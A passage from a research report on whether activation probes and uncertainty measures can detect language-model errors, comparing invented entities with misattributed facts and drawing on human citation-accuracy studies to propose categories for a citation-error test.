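Another limit, which a larger sample would not remove, is that the activations before the answer are the same for all five answers to a question. A signal read from them can at best estimate how often the model will get that question wrong.

The study also tested semantic entropy, calculated from the five answers. Its AUROC was 0.71 to 0.83 for separating famous from fabricated athletes and, in the three larger models, 0.78 to 0.87 for separating wrong from right answers. Brzezinka concludes that semantic entropy detects errors better than the spread measures do, but the two were tested on different sets of athletes. For error detection, the semantic entropy figures cover all 126 athletes, including the obscure and fabricated ones, while the spread measures were tested on only the 42 famous ones.

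That makes the task much easier. In the 11B model, 19 famous athletes count as correct under strict grading. If everyone else counts as wrong, the errors consist of 84 unfamiliar athletes and 23 famous ones. A detector that perfectly separated famous athletes from the rest, and guessed among the famous ones, would score

$$\frac{84 \times 1 + 23 \times 0.5}{107} \approx 0.89$$

This is slightly more than semantic entropy's 0.87, so that figure gives no reason to think that semantic entropy detects errors about famous athletes. There is some reason to doubt that it does. Average semantic entropy for famous athletes fell from 0.91 in the smallest model to 0.26 in the largest, which means the largest model's answers were more consistent. Some of those consistent answers were still false, and the model failed the strict grading on more than half of the famous athletes.

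As a check, Brzezinka ran the same Polish questions on two Gemma-4 models, which answered correctly for only 3 and 7 of the 42 famous athletes under strict grading. For cities and writers, the familiarity signal was nearly as strong as in Bielik, but it dropped to between 0.66 and 0.87 for athletes and musicians, who are known mainly in Poland. This fits the evidence from Brzezinka's study of graded popularity that familiarity depends heavily on a model's training data.

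### Confident errors about facts the model knows

The studies so far test whether a model recognises the subject. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues look at cases where it also knows the answer. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters using the method from *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, which adds ordinary text to questions a model reliably gets right. They counted an answer as known only if the model was right six times out of six. By this measure, Llama-3.1-8B knew 66% of the answers in one standard question set and 31% in another.

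In one case, after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate" was added, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Between 3% and 14% of known answers became wrong in this way, depending on the model, the questions and the added text.

To check that the models knew these answers, Simhi and colleagues steered the activations towards those of correct answers. This fixed 13% to 21% of the errors on known answers, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had always got wrong.

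Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known answers were above the certainty threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. The signals therefore miss a substantial share of these errors, although most did come with some sign of uncertainty. The confident errors recurred across prompts more than chance would predict. With Mistral and one set of questions, the confident errors under two different prompts overlapped by about 41% on average, compared with 14% for random samples of errors of the same size.

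The problem may be worse in the versions of models that people use. In Simhi and colleagues' earlier study, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or more. Errors from Gemma-2-27B showed at least as much certainty as those from the smaller 9-billion-parameter version.

*HACK* also compares methods for deciding when a model should withhold its answer. Methods based on certainty did well on errors in general but much worse on the confident ones. Part of that drop was guaranteed, because Simhi and colleagues had selected those errors for high certainty. More informatively, a linear probe on the activations did almost as well on confident errors as on the rest. A probe trained with extra examples of confident errors did slightly better.

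Cheang and colleagues may have got poor results from probes because they studied a different kind of error. Simhi and colleagues' models had learned the right answer and then gave another one, and that conflict could leave a trace in the activations. LLaMA may never have learned who many people's parents were, in which case the wrong answer would have nothing to conflict with. A misattribution could be of either type. The false claim about BERT is probably closer to the first, and an invented detail from the methods section of a well-known paper is probably closer to the second.

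Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found a similar advantage for probes on numerical questions about company accounts. Wang sampled eight further answers to each question and looked at the cases where all eight agreed with the original answer. In one set of questions, 15% to 23% of these unanimous answers were wrong. Probes detected the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best signal from the output. The probes' advantage is real but smaller than a comparison with chance (0.5) suggests, because a probe on an untrained copy of one of the models reached about 0.63 in a pilot. Wang also gave the models the accounts, so the difficulty was not in recognising a name.

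The evidence above does not cover false statements that a model has learned as facts. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) treats these as a separate type of error and argues that uncertainty is a weak signal for them, because the model can be confident and consistent. It recommends comparing the answer with outside evidence instead. *HACK* counted a question as missing knowledge if the model got it wrong all six times, even if it gave the same wrong answer each time. A model could learn this type of error about a scientific paper if many authors have repeated the same mistaken description of it.

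### No direct comparison so far

No published study appears to have tested the same activation-based detector on both invented entities and false claims about real ones, using the same correct statements for comparison, though several come close.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tests models on one set of texts with altered facts about real entities and another with invented entities. It asks the models to judge the texts and does not read their activations. Stronger models were generally more likely to express uncertainty about the invented entities. With altered facts, even models that noticed something was wrong often failed to locate or correct it. *HAD* (2025) also separates fabricated entities from other factual errors, and it also relies on a language model that reads the finished text.

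*Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares a model's internal activations and next-token predictions on matched sentences about real and fictional inventors. The entropy of the next-token prediction was 1.5 to 2.5 for the real inventors and 3.4 to 6.3 for the fictional ones. The activations for real inventors pointed to specific facts, while those for fictional ones contained only fragments of the name. This is more evidence that models register invented names, but the paper compares fictional inventors with correct recall about real ones, not with false claims about them.

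That leaves the Bielik study, which has both fabricated names and wrong answers about famous people in the same models. The reference group is every famous athlete in its first comparison but only those the model described correctly in its second. The study is also too small to show whether $\Delta$ for a probe is closer to 0.3 or to zero, because the three larger models each described between 9 and 26 famous athletes incorrectly.

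## Evidence that trained probes catch more than unfamiliar names

Cheang and colleagues trained each of their probes on 2,000 short completions about parents, spouses and birthdays. A probe trained on a wider range of errors might learn something closer to falsehood itself. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They trained probes on long answers from five models, the largest of which was Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

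### Labels for the tokens of a long answer

A long answer usually mixes true and false details, so a single label for the whole answer has little use. Obeso and colleagues wrote prompts about specialised topics, notable people, published research and landmark American court cases, and told the models to give as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then picked out the names, dates, numbers and references in each answer and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated.

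The labels apply to entities instead of whole claims because an entity occupies particular tokens. A detector can score a name as the model writes it, but it has to wait for the end of the sentence to judge a claim. Claude's instructions required an entity to be correct in its context as well as real, so the labels cover misattributions, such as a real date attached to the wrong event, as well as invented entities.

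Obeso and colleagues illustrate this with an answer by Llama-3.1-8B about Riley v. California, a 2014 Supreme Court case on searching mobile phones without a warrant. The model gave the right citation, petitioner and city, but three other details did not hold up:

- It dated the shooting behind the arrest to April 13, 2010. The correct date is August 2, 2009.
- It named the victim as Jonathan M. Madero. Sources call him Webster.
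- It identified the seized phone as a BlackBerry Curve 8330. Sources mention a phone but not the model.

All three count as hallucinated. The date is a misattribution, while Madero appears to be an invented person in an account of a real case. The BlackBerry is a real product, but the search did not establish whether it was the right one. A detector that responds only to unfamiliar names might flag Madero but would not flag the date or the phone.

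The prompts make this a harder test than it may seem. Models often refused to answer questions about less famous cases, so the researchers used only landmark ones. The legal and biographical errors should therefore mostly be false details about well-known subjects, where detectors are most likely to fail.

### Training on the most suspicious token

The linear probe has the same form as before, but it gives each token $i$ a score $p_i$, using the activations at a layer about 95% of the way through the model.

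The labelled span is often longer than the mistake. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong, and a probe trained to give all the tokens a high score would learn to react to harmless words. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two penalties:

$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_{i \in T} c_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s \in S} \text{BCE}\left(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\right)$$

BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label, which is 1 for hallucinated and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers all tokens $T$, with a weight $c_i$ of 10 for tokens inside a labelled entity and 1 for the rest. The second sum covers the labelled spans $S$ and includes only the highest-scoring token in each. The researchers raised $\omega$ from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, the probe could correctly flag a wrong date by scoring just one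 of its tokens high, but it had to score every token of a correct date low to avoid flagging it.

This should help with misattributions, where nothing before the false detail can give the error away.

A stronger version of the detector adds adapters, small sets of extra weights inserted into the model's layers and trained together with the probe. Adapters improve detection but also change the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, a penalty on changes to the output kept the AUROC at 0.89 and left the model's score on a general-knowledge test almost unchanged.

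### Results for Llama-3.3-70B

Each cell below gives the AUROC, then recall at a 10% false-positive rate. The probes' training data included trivia and long factual answers, some of them on medical topics, but nothing from the medical or mathematics test sets.

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
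| Long medical answers | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| Trivia questions | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79, 40% | 0.86, 69% | 0.88, 65% |

The comparison on long answers is somewhat unfair to semantic entropy. To score an entity, Obeso and colleagues cut the answer off just before it, sampled ten continuations and measured how much their meanings differed. A model describing a court case could truthfully continue in many ways, so differences in meaning need not indicate an error. The gap between the methods is smaller on trivia questions, which have one answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model it almost disappears, with 0.91 for semantic entropy and 0.92 for the linear probe. The trivia scores are probably also inflated for every method, because the researchers kept only questions that a model got right or wrong in all five attempts.

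Asking the models directly worked much less well on long answers. When the researchers quoted a sentence from an answer and asked the model whether it contained a hallucination, the AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia. The activations evidently contain information about long answers that the models' judgments do not reflect.

Even so, the probe is far from reliable enough to use as a filter. In one experiment on short factual questions, the system stopped and declined to answer whenever the probe's score for any token was above 0.5. Llama-3.3-70B then attempted 19% of the questions instead of 76%, and its accuracy on those rose from 28% to 50%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from about 55% to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 21% to 10%.

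### Errors without an unfamiliar name

Sensitivity to unfamiliar names alone does not easily explain some of these results. Dates were among the most common entities in the answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and the probes did about as well on them as on people and organisations, even though "April 13, 2010" is not unfamiliar in the way that "Jonathan M. Madero" is. Unfamiliarity could still explain the date results, because some of the wrong dates belong to invented papers or events, and attention could carry the unfamiliarity of the subject to the tokens of the date. That would not explain the detection of wrong dates in accounts of famous cases, but the published scores do not separate these two kinds of wrong date.

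The mathematics result is harder to explain by unfamiliar names, because solutions to mathematics problems contain few names. However, each solution's score is the highest score of any token in it, so longer solutions have more chances to produce a high score, and wrong solutions may tend to be longer. Length can't fully explain the result, though, since token probability and entropy, scored in the same way, reached only 0.78 and 0.69 in the larger model.

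Wang's study of company accounts avoids the problem of unfamiliar names more cleanly, because the model is given the accounts. Wang sorted the confident errors by cause. In some, the model used the right figures but did the wrong calculation, and in others it got the sign wrong. Probes separated these errors from confident correct answers with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.81, compared with 0.47 to 0.61 for a classifier that combined four output signals.

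The errors in that study that most resemble misattribution are those where the model takes a real figure from the wrong line or year. On these errors, the probes scored 0.66 to 0.76 and the combined output signals scored 0.57 to 0.69. The probes still did better, but their advantage was smaller.

These results show that probes can detect more than unfamiliar names, but not that they detect false answers as such, because a probe can also respond to the difficulty of the question. Wang trained another probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On the confident answers it reached 0.70 to 0.73, and a probe that also used the answer scored at most 0.04 higher. Most of the signal was therefore present before the model began to answer.

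A difficulty signal is still useful for deciding which answers to check. For Qwen3-8B, reviewing the 20% of answers that the main probe ranked as most suspicious would catch 45% of the errors, compared with 37% when ranking by P(True). But a difficulty signal gives the same score to true and false answers to the same question, so it can't show on its own whether a particular statement about a paper is false.

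Wang's probes also transferred poorly. AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when a probe trained on one set of financial questions was tested on another. This seems at odds with the transfer to mathematics. The variety of the training data may explain the difference, since Obeso and colleagues found that transfer depended on what the probes were trained on. Probes trained only on trivia did about 0.10 worse on long answers than probes trained on long answers, while probes trained on long answers did less than 0.05 worse on trivia than probes trained on trivia.

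### How far to trust the labels

These scores depend on the accuracy of Claude's labels. A person who checked 50 of the labelled spans agreed with 84% of them. Because the sample is so small, that result is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 71% to 92%.

Obeso and colleagues also inserted 904 errors into 100 passages based on Wikipedia articles, including wrong dates, wrong numbers and quotations attributed to the wrong person. Most of these are misattributions in the sense used here. Claude found 729 of the 904 errors, or 80.6%. It failed to pick out the other 175 at all, so errors like these would be missing from the test set rather than counted as correct statements. If errors that Claude overlooks are also harder for a probe to detect, the published scores are too high.

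Claude also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. This may matter more, because these mistakes are probably not random. Claude had instructions to be sceptical of obscure claims and to choose "Insufficient Information" when it could not confirm one, and that label counts as hallucinated. So some true statements about obscure subjects will count as errors, and a probe that responds to obscurity will score higher for flagging them. Using labels from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, changed the AUROC by only about 0.01, but those labels would have the same bias if Opus followed the same instructions.

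Tests across models raise a similar doubt. A probe on one model lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC when it scored another model's text. Obeso and colleagues take this as a sign that their probes detect general features of factuality, but a familiarity signal would transfer too, because language models learn from overlapping text and a name that is unfamiliar to one will often be unfamiliar to another. The probes also did worse on text from larger models. The researchers suggest that larger models' text contains true facts that the smaller model hasn't learned. If so, the smaller model's probe is wrongly flagging true but unfamiliar statements, as a familiarity detector would.

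### Errors in the parts of a reference

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models to list papers from memory on 50 topics in computer science, which produced 108,000 references. They looked up each one in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works, and had GPT-5.4-mini search the web for those that did not fully match. Title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a paper's permanent identifier) each got a separate label. Two experts reviewed 200 labels and agreed with 93% of them.

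The separate labels make it possible to estimate how many errors concern real papers. When Qwen2.5-32B listed 15 references at a time, 40.2% of its titles were correct but only 13.1% of its author lists. Even if every correct author list accompanied a correct title, that would leave

$$40.2\% - 13.1\% = 27.1\%$$

of the references with a correct title and wrong authors. In other words, the model got the authors wrong for at least two-thirds of the papers it named correctly. A few of these titles may match a real paper by chance, since some titles are quite generic. Most are presumably citation errors in references to real papers, and a study that called every bad reference "fabricated" would hide them.

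Chen and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-32B's activations reveal such errors. They ran each finished reference back through the model and trained a separate probe on the tokens of each field. The probes detected errors in their own fields with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92, highest for the author field. On fields they had not been trained on, their AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.59, close to guessing.

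This weak transfer between fields counts against the idea that the probes simply detect papers that don't exist. Such a signal should appear in every field of an invented reference, so a probe trained on authors should also work on titles. The result counts equally against a general signal of falsehood. A more mundane explanation is that a probe trained only on people's names learns features that years and identifiers don't have. Transfer was noticeably better in a second model, Mistral-Small-24B, and the probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on all types of entity at once did about equally well on each type. Both kinds of signal may therefore exist, and training on a single field may be too narrow for a probe to learn what the fields share.

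Some of the success within fields probably comes from the surface of the text. The probe for years worked best at layer 2 of 64, where it reached 0.83, and got worse in later layers. At such an early layer, it may have learned little more than which years tend to be wrong. The author probe reached at least 0.89 at every layer, which suggests that the surface form of a list of names is also informative. Testing the probes on an untrained copy of the model, a control Wang used, would show how informative it is.

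### Neurons that may cause citation errors

Chen and colleagues then looked for individual neurons that contribute to the errors. They measured each neuron's contribution relative to its layer's output, and trained a classifier to predict errors from as few neurons as possible. They repeated this on 20 random subsamples. They kept the neurons that the classifier chose in more than 60% of the subsamples and that were more active when the field was wrong. This left 30 to 224 neurons per field, out of nearly 1.8 million.

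Multiplying the activity of the title neurons by four reduced title accuracy from 76.3% to 4.7%. Switching neurons off had smaller and less consistent effects. Switching off the title neurons raised title accuracy to 82.8%, and switching off the author neurons raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%. In the same kind of test, identifier accuracy hardly changed, year accuracy fell slightly, and venue accuracy fell from 41.2% to 35.1%.

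The statistics behind these results are weak. Each setting used about 100 references, so the improvement in titles amounts to six or seven references. The significance tests had five observations, one per field. Amplifying the neurons lowered accuracy in all five fields, which gives $p = 0.031$, the smallest value this test can produce with five observations ($1/2^5$). Switching off the chosen neurons gave better results than switching off random ones in four fields and nearly the same result in the fifth ($p = 0.062$).

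The control experiment only switched random neurons off, so it can't show whether amplifying random neurons would do similar damage. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced author accuracy to zero and identifier accuracy to 2.4%, which looks more like general disruption than a specific effect on titles. Doubling their activity, a gentler change, lowered title accuracy by only three points. A large effect from an extreme setting is poor evidence about what a neuron normally does, as with Che and Li's work on the unknown-entity latent.

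### What a pooled score can hide

Neither group scored its probes separately on real and invented entities. Obeso and colleagues divided their results by type of entity, such as date or person, and Chen and colleagues divided theirs by field. Two different errors count toward the same score in another of Obeso and colleagues' examples, a reference list on postpartum mania. One item is a real committee opinion with a wrong issue number, and another is an article that Claude could not find.

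The pooled score does set some limits on the missing ones. AUROC is an average over errors, so if $f$ is the share of errors that are misattributions, and both groups of errors are compared with the same correct items,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = f \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{misattributed}} + (1-f) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{invented}}$$

The linear probe's AUROC on long answers is 0.87. If a quarter of the errors were misattributions and the probe detected every invented entity perfectly, its AUROC on misattributions could be as low as 0.48, no better than guessing. If half were misattributions, it would have to be at least 0.74. The true share is unknown but probably well above a quarter, given the famous court cases, the biographies and the many dates. The probe therefore probably does better than chance on misattributions, though it could still do much worse on them than on invented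 names.

For references, the labels give a minimum for $f$ if citation errors take the place of misattributions in the formula. Author lists were wrong in 86.9% of Qwen's references, and at least 27.1% of its references had wrong authors but a correct title. At least 31% of the author errors therefore concern papers with a correct title. The author probe scored 0.92 overall. Even if it was perfect on all the other errors, its AUROC on these must have been at least

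$$\frac{0.92 - 0.69}{0.31} \approx 0.74$$

This is a rough estimate, because the probe scores tokens instead of whole references and its test set may have contained a different mix of errors. Still, it is some of the best available evidence that a probe can detect errors about real papers.

This score is weaker evidence that the probe detects anything beyond familiarity. Models probably get the authors right mostly for famous papers and wrong for less famous ones, so a signal for how well known a paper is could produce much of the score. Cheang and colleagues found this with people, where page views alone did nearly as well as a probe on errors that depended little on the subject. Testing the author probe on papers with similar citation counts would help separate the two explanations, and Chen and colleagues' labels would make such a test fairly easy.

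A wrong author list is also a different kind of mistake from a false claim about a paper's findings. Authors and titles appear together in every reference list that cites the paper, so a model has many chances to learn which names belong with which title, but it may see a particular finding only once or twice, if at all. None of these studies reports a separate score for false claims about a real paper's findings.

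## Choosing error categories from studies of citation and quotation accuracy

A test that scores false claims about real papers separately needs labels that distinguish them from other errors. Researchers who check references in scientific journals have used such labels since the 1980s. Their studies also show how often people misdescribe real sources without using a language model.

### How researchers check references

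Most of these studies follow the same steps:

1. The researchers choose some journals and draw a random sample of references from their articles.
2. They obtain a copy of each source.
3. They find the statements in the article that rely on it.
4. Raters, usually experts in the field, compare each statement with the source and decide whether the source supports it.

Checking quotation accuracy takes a lot of work, so the samples are small. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 such studies, half of which examined fewer than 165 references each.

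The raters keep citation errors, such as a misspelled author's name or a wrong page number, apart from quotation errors. Jergas and Baethge excluded references so wrong that nobody could find the source, which means their rates would not have included invented papers.

Most studies also grade quotation errors as major or minor. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) lists three types of major error: the source does not support the statement, has nothing to do with it, or contradicts it. In one example, an article claimed that the blood lead levels of its human subjects were too low to be associated with kidney failure. The source it cited was a study of rats whose kidney failure persisted even after their lead levels had returned to normal.

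Minor errors leave the main point of the source intact. One article reported no link between cancer and vitamin A in the blood, but its source covered only breast cancer. Another referred to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

A secondary or indirect reference points to a work that repeats a finding, such as a review article, instead of the study that produced it. Some researchers count these as minor errors, some count them separately, and some ignore them.

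Raters agree fairly well overall. A common measure of agreement is kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) reports an average kappa of 0.73 across the seven studies that reported it. But the only study in the 2015 review that calculated kappa separately for minor errors got 0.26, which is poor.

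### How often medical papers misdescribe their sources

The three reviews give different totals:

| Review | Studies | All errors | Major | Minor | Secondary references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge, 2015 | 28 | 25.4% | 11.9% | 11.5% | Counted as minor in some studies |
| Mogull, 2017 | 15 | 14.5% | 9.4% | 5.1% | 10.4%, not in the total |
| Baethge and Jergas, 2025 | 46 | 16.9% | 8.0% | 7.8% | 5.3% |

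Mogull reports major and minor errors as shares of all errors, so the table converts them to shares of all statements. The columns for the other two reviews do not add up exactly because not every study reported every type of error.

The 2025 review covers 32,074 statements that rely on a source and updates the 2015 review by the same two researchers, Baethge and Jergas. The error rate fell from 25.4% to 16.9% because they changed their method, not because accuracy improved. When they recalculated the rate for the original 28 studies using the new method, they got 17.0%. They also found no trend in error rates between 1984 and 2022.

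### Errors per reference and errors per statement

The new method follows Mogull's point about denominators. Most of the original studies divided the number of wrong statements by the number of references and called the result a percentage. This isn't a true percentage, because one reference can support several statements. Suppose an article cites the same paper for three statements and misdescribes it in one. Dividing by references counts one error for one reference, although only one of the three statements is wrong. If every reference supported two statements and all of them were wrong, the result would be 200%.

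In four studies that reported both numbers, each reference supported 1.66 statements on average. For the 15 studies together, Mogull calculated

$$\frac{804 \text{ errors}}{3{,}337 \text{ references}} = 0.241, \qquad \frac{804 \text{ errors}}{5{,}535 \text{ statements}} = 14.5\%$$

The first figure is close to the 2015 review's 25.4%, and most of the disagreement between the two reviews comes from this difference in method.

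However, the correction may go too far. Ten of the 15 studies did not report how many statements they had checked, so Mogull estimated this by multiplying each study's number of references by 1.66. In one of the ten, a study of eye journals, the raters reported a result only for the first statement linked to each reference, and found 50 errors in 200 references. If they checked one statement per reference, 25% of the statements they checked were wrong, but the correction reduces this to 15.1%.

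Mogull's figures suggest that this is more than an isolated problem. The five studies that counted statements had a combined error rate of 21%, compared with 11% for the ten that needed the correction. One orthopaedic study with a rate of 34% explains part of the gap, but the other four still have a combined rate of 17%. Baethge and Jergas found a similar gap, with 21.5% for studies that needed no correction and 12.7% for those that did. They conclude that their overall estimate is conservative. The true average for medical journals may be closer to one statement in five than one in six.

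The same problem will arise in tests of language models. A model's answer may contain several claims about one paper, so a test should count each claim separately and report the share that are wrong.

### Differences between studies and between fields

Average error rates don't describe individual journals well. Baethge and Jergas estimate that a similar new study could find a total error rate from 5% to 46%. Mogull describes two orthopaedic studies, only a year or two apart, with rates of 34.2% and 17.9%. Two journals appeared in both studies, and each had nearly the same rate both times, so the difference seems to come from the other journals rather than from stricter raters. More prestigious journals had slightly lower error rates, but prestige explained little of the variation.

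Errors are about as common in other fields. *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals* (Smith and Cumberledge, 2020) checked 250 citations in high-impact journals and found errors in 25%. In psychology, *The problem of miscitation in psychological science* (Cobb, Crumly and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,347 claims with the original findings and judged that 9.5% completely mischaracterised the earlier research and another 9.3% left out important nuances. In the briefs that the American Psychological Association submits to inform courts about research, 7% of citations completely misrepresented the research and another 20% omitted key qualifiers, according to *Why citation accuracy matters in psychological science* (2025).

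Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, used cited researchers as raters, asking 2,648 of them whether a paragraph from someone else's article cited their work appropriately. The researchers said no in 16.6% of cases, with no significant difference between disciplines. Only about 2% of the people invited took part, probably because spam filters blocked many invitations, and those who did may not be typical.

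The same survey shows how much the total error rate depends on what raters count as an error. Of the respondents, 62.4% said their article fully supported the statement and 29.5% said it partly did. Counting partial support as an error would raise the rate from 16.6% to 38%. But 44% of authors who thought a citation oversimplified their work still called it appropriate.

Estimates differ much less for serious errors. In Wakeling and colleagues' survey, 6.5% of respondents said their article was unrelated to the statement and 1.6% said their article contradicted it, for a total of 8.1%. The 2025 medical review found a rate of 8.0% for major errors, and Cobb and colleagues found 9.5%. These are averages, and individual studies vary widely around them, but the agreement between different fields and methods is a good reason to build a test mainly on major errors.

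The survey also suggests that outright contradiction is fairly rare. Contradicted claims are easy to write by reversing a true sentence, but a test made up mostly of them would not resemble the errors people make.

At these rates, if a researcher copies statements about other papers from published articles and labels them "correct" without checking, roughly one in six may be wrong to some degree.

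### How errors pass from paper to paper

Some errors appear many times because authors copy them. *Theory of citing* (2011) examines misprints in references to twelve well-known papers. For one of these papers, 196 references contained misprints, but there were only 45 different misprints. According to *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, the most common misprint appeared 78 times. 78 authors are very unlikely to have made the same typing mistake independently.

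*Read before you cite!* uses such figures to estimate how many authors read the papers they cite. If everyone who introduced a new misprint had read the paper and everyone who repeated one had not, at most 45 of the 196, or 23%, would be readers. A fuller model lowers this to about 20%. The estimate assumes that authors who repeat a misprint haven't read the paper. This is doubtful, because an author can read a paper carefully and still copy the reference from someone else's list, so repeated misprints are much stronger evidence of copying than of not reading.

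False descriptions of sources also spread from paper to paper. Wakeling and colleagues mention a commentary that criticised a scale for judging the quality of medical studies. Among later papers that cited it indirectly, 98% presented the commentary as supporting use of the scale. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) looks for the same effect using an automated measure of how faithfully 13 million citing sentences reflect their sources. When one paper described a source inaccurately, later papers that cited both described the source even less faithfully.

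A language model trained on these papers could learn the false description as a fact, and uncertainty is a weak signal for such errors. A test should therefore record whether a false claim about a paper already appears in other publications. If it does, the detector may give a low score because the model learned the claim, not because it failed to compare the claim with its knowledge.

Authors also copy references to papers that do not exist. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) mentions one invented reference that appeared in 16 independent papers. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, traced another to an early draft of a different paper, whose authors later corrected the reference. Ansari suggests that a language model learned the reference from that draft, although a person could equally have copied it. An invented paper that has spread this way may be familiar to a model, so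 it would be a poor choice for testing whether a detector responds to unfamiliar names.

### Eight categories for a test

The studies of publishing supply most of the categories a test needs, but they do not cover invented works. The examples below use the two papers from the start of this report and the made-up paper on tidal gating.

| Category | Example | Term in studies of publishing | How to check it |
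|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong bibliographic detail | Vaswani and colleagues published "Attention Is All You Need" in 2019. | Citation error | Look up the reference |
| Claim absent from the source | "Attention Is All You Need" reports that readers preferred the Transformer's translations to those of professionals. | Major quotation error | Read the whole source |
| Claim contradicted by the source | "Attention Is All You Need" reports that the Transformer translated less accurately than earlier designs. | Major quotation error | Find the relevant passage |
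| True claim credited to the wrong source | "Attention Is All You Need" introduced BERT. | Major quotation error | Read the source and find the right one |
| Overstated claim | "Attention Is All You Need" proved that the Transformer is best for every language task. | Usually a minor quotation error | Judge how far the evidence goes |
| Secondary source cited as the original | An article gives the BERT paper as its source for the fact that the Transformer dates from 2017. | Secondary reference | Trace the claim to its origin |
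| Invented work by real authors | Vaswani and Shazeer wrote "Tidal Gating for Low-Memory Translation". | None | Look up the reference |
| Wholly invented work | Marlowe and Okonjo wrote "Tidal Gating for Low-Memory Translation". | None | Look up the reference |

In the terms of this report, the claims that are absent, contradicted, overstated or credited to the wrong source are all misattributions.

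Raters in the human studies usually have no reason to separate an invented claim from a true claim with the wrong source. They check the cited source, don't find the claim, and record a major error. The difference matters for a test of internal signals because a model may have read many times that a paper introduced BERT. In the false sentence that credits "Attention Is All You Need" with BERT, the title and the claim are both familiar, and only the link between them is wrong. An invented finding about readers' preferences has no such support in the training text.

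Some recent schemes for automated checking subdivide claims that are absent from the cited source. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) distinguishes a source on an unrelated topic from one that covers the right topic but never discusses the claim. It counts both as major errors, along with contradiction, and counts a claim that goes further than its source as a minor error. The distinction could be useful for choosing test items, because someone who knows only a paper's title could often spot an unrelated topic, and perhaps a model could too.

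### Composite references

Some references do not fit neatly into the table because they combine parts of real works. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked the reference lists of 50 survey papers about language models and found 13 fabricated references. Nine were composites, which İlter calls "chimeric". Each part is plausible, and some parts come from real publications, but no publication matches the whole reference.

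One of the nine is a paper on understanding spoken language called "ContrastiveMix", by Lin, Chen and Liu. A real paper by Do, Lee and Hwang presents a method called ContrastiveMix, but it is about searching for documents across languages. Another composite gives the correct identifier for Self-Refine, a real paper by Madaan and colleagues, but adds "with GPT-4" to the title and replaces the authors with invented ones.

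Simple checks often miss these references. The identifier given for Self-Refine leads to a real paper on the right subject, which seems to confirm the reference. Comparing the listed authors with the real paper's authors helps only if a title search finds that paper, and for five of the nine references it did not. İlter's automated comparison flagged only two.

Researchers disagree about where to draw the line. Imagine a reference that credits "Attention Is All You Need" to Marlowe and Okonjo:

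- Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, would count it as hallucinated, because their definition includes a real title with substantially wrong authors. They ignore differences in year or venue.
- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) would probably count it as hallucinated too. One of its examples has a real title, venue and identifier, but lists prominent researchers who did not write the paper.
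- *CiteCheck* would probably treat it as a minor corruption, because the title is intact. Its major category is for invented titles.
- *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) grades references by how closely they match an indexed publication, from "probable real" down to "fabrication", so the answer would depend on the score.

Under this report's definitions, the reference contains a citation error, because the paper exists and a reader can find it. The same is true of a reference that Ansari classifies as "partial attribute corruption". This reference names a real paper about a reasoning benchmark, but omits two of its authors, adds another and gives the wrong conference.

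Such cases are common enough to affect a test. Ansari studied 100 references that the company GPTZero had identified as hallucinated in papers accepted by a leading AI conference. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same 100 through an automated checker. It classified 34 as only partly suspect or as genuine, and titles in each of those two groups averaged at least 93% similarity to a real paper's title. If a test put all 100 in its "invented" group, a familiarity detector would classify many of the titles as familiar. Its AUROC for invented entities would fall, and $\Delta$, the gap between its scores for invented entities and misattributions, would look smaller than it is.

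A workable rule is to classify a reference by whether its title or identifier leads to one particular real work. If it does, as with Self-Refine, the reference contains citation errors. If nothing in the reference leads to a real work, the work is invented. Cases such as ContrastiveMix, where only the name of a method is real, belong in a separate group outside the main comparison, because models may well confuse them with real works. Some models have mistaken made-up personal names for the similar names of public figures, and a nearly correct title could cause the same error.

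### What an internal signal could register

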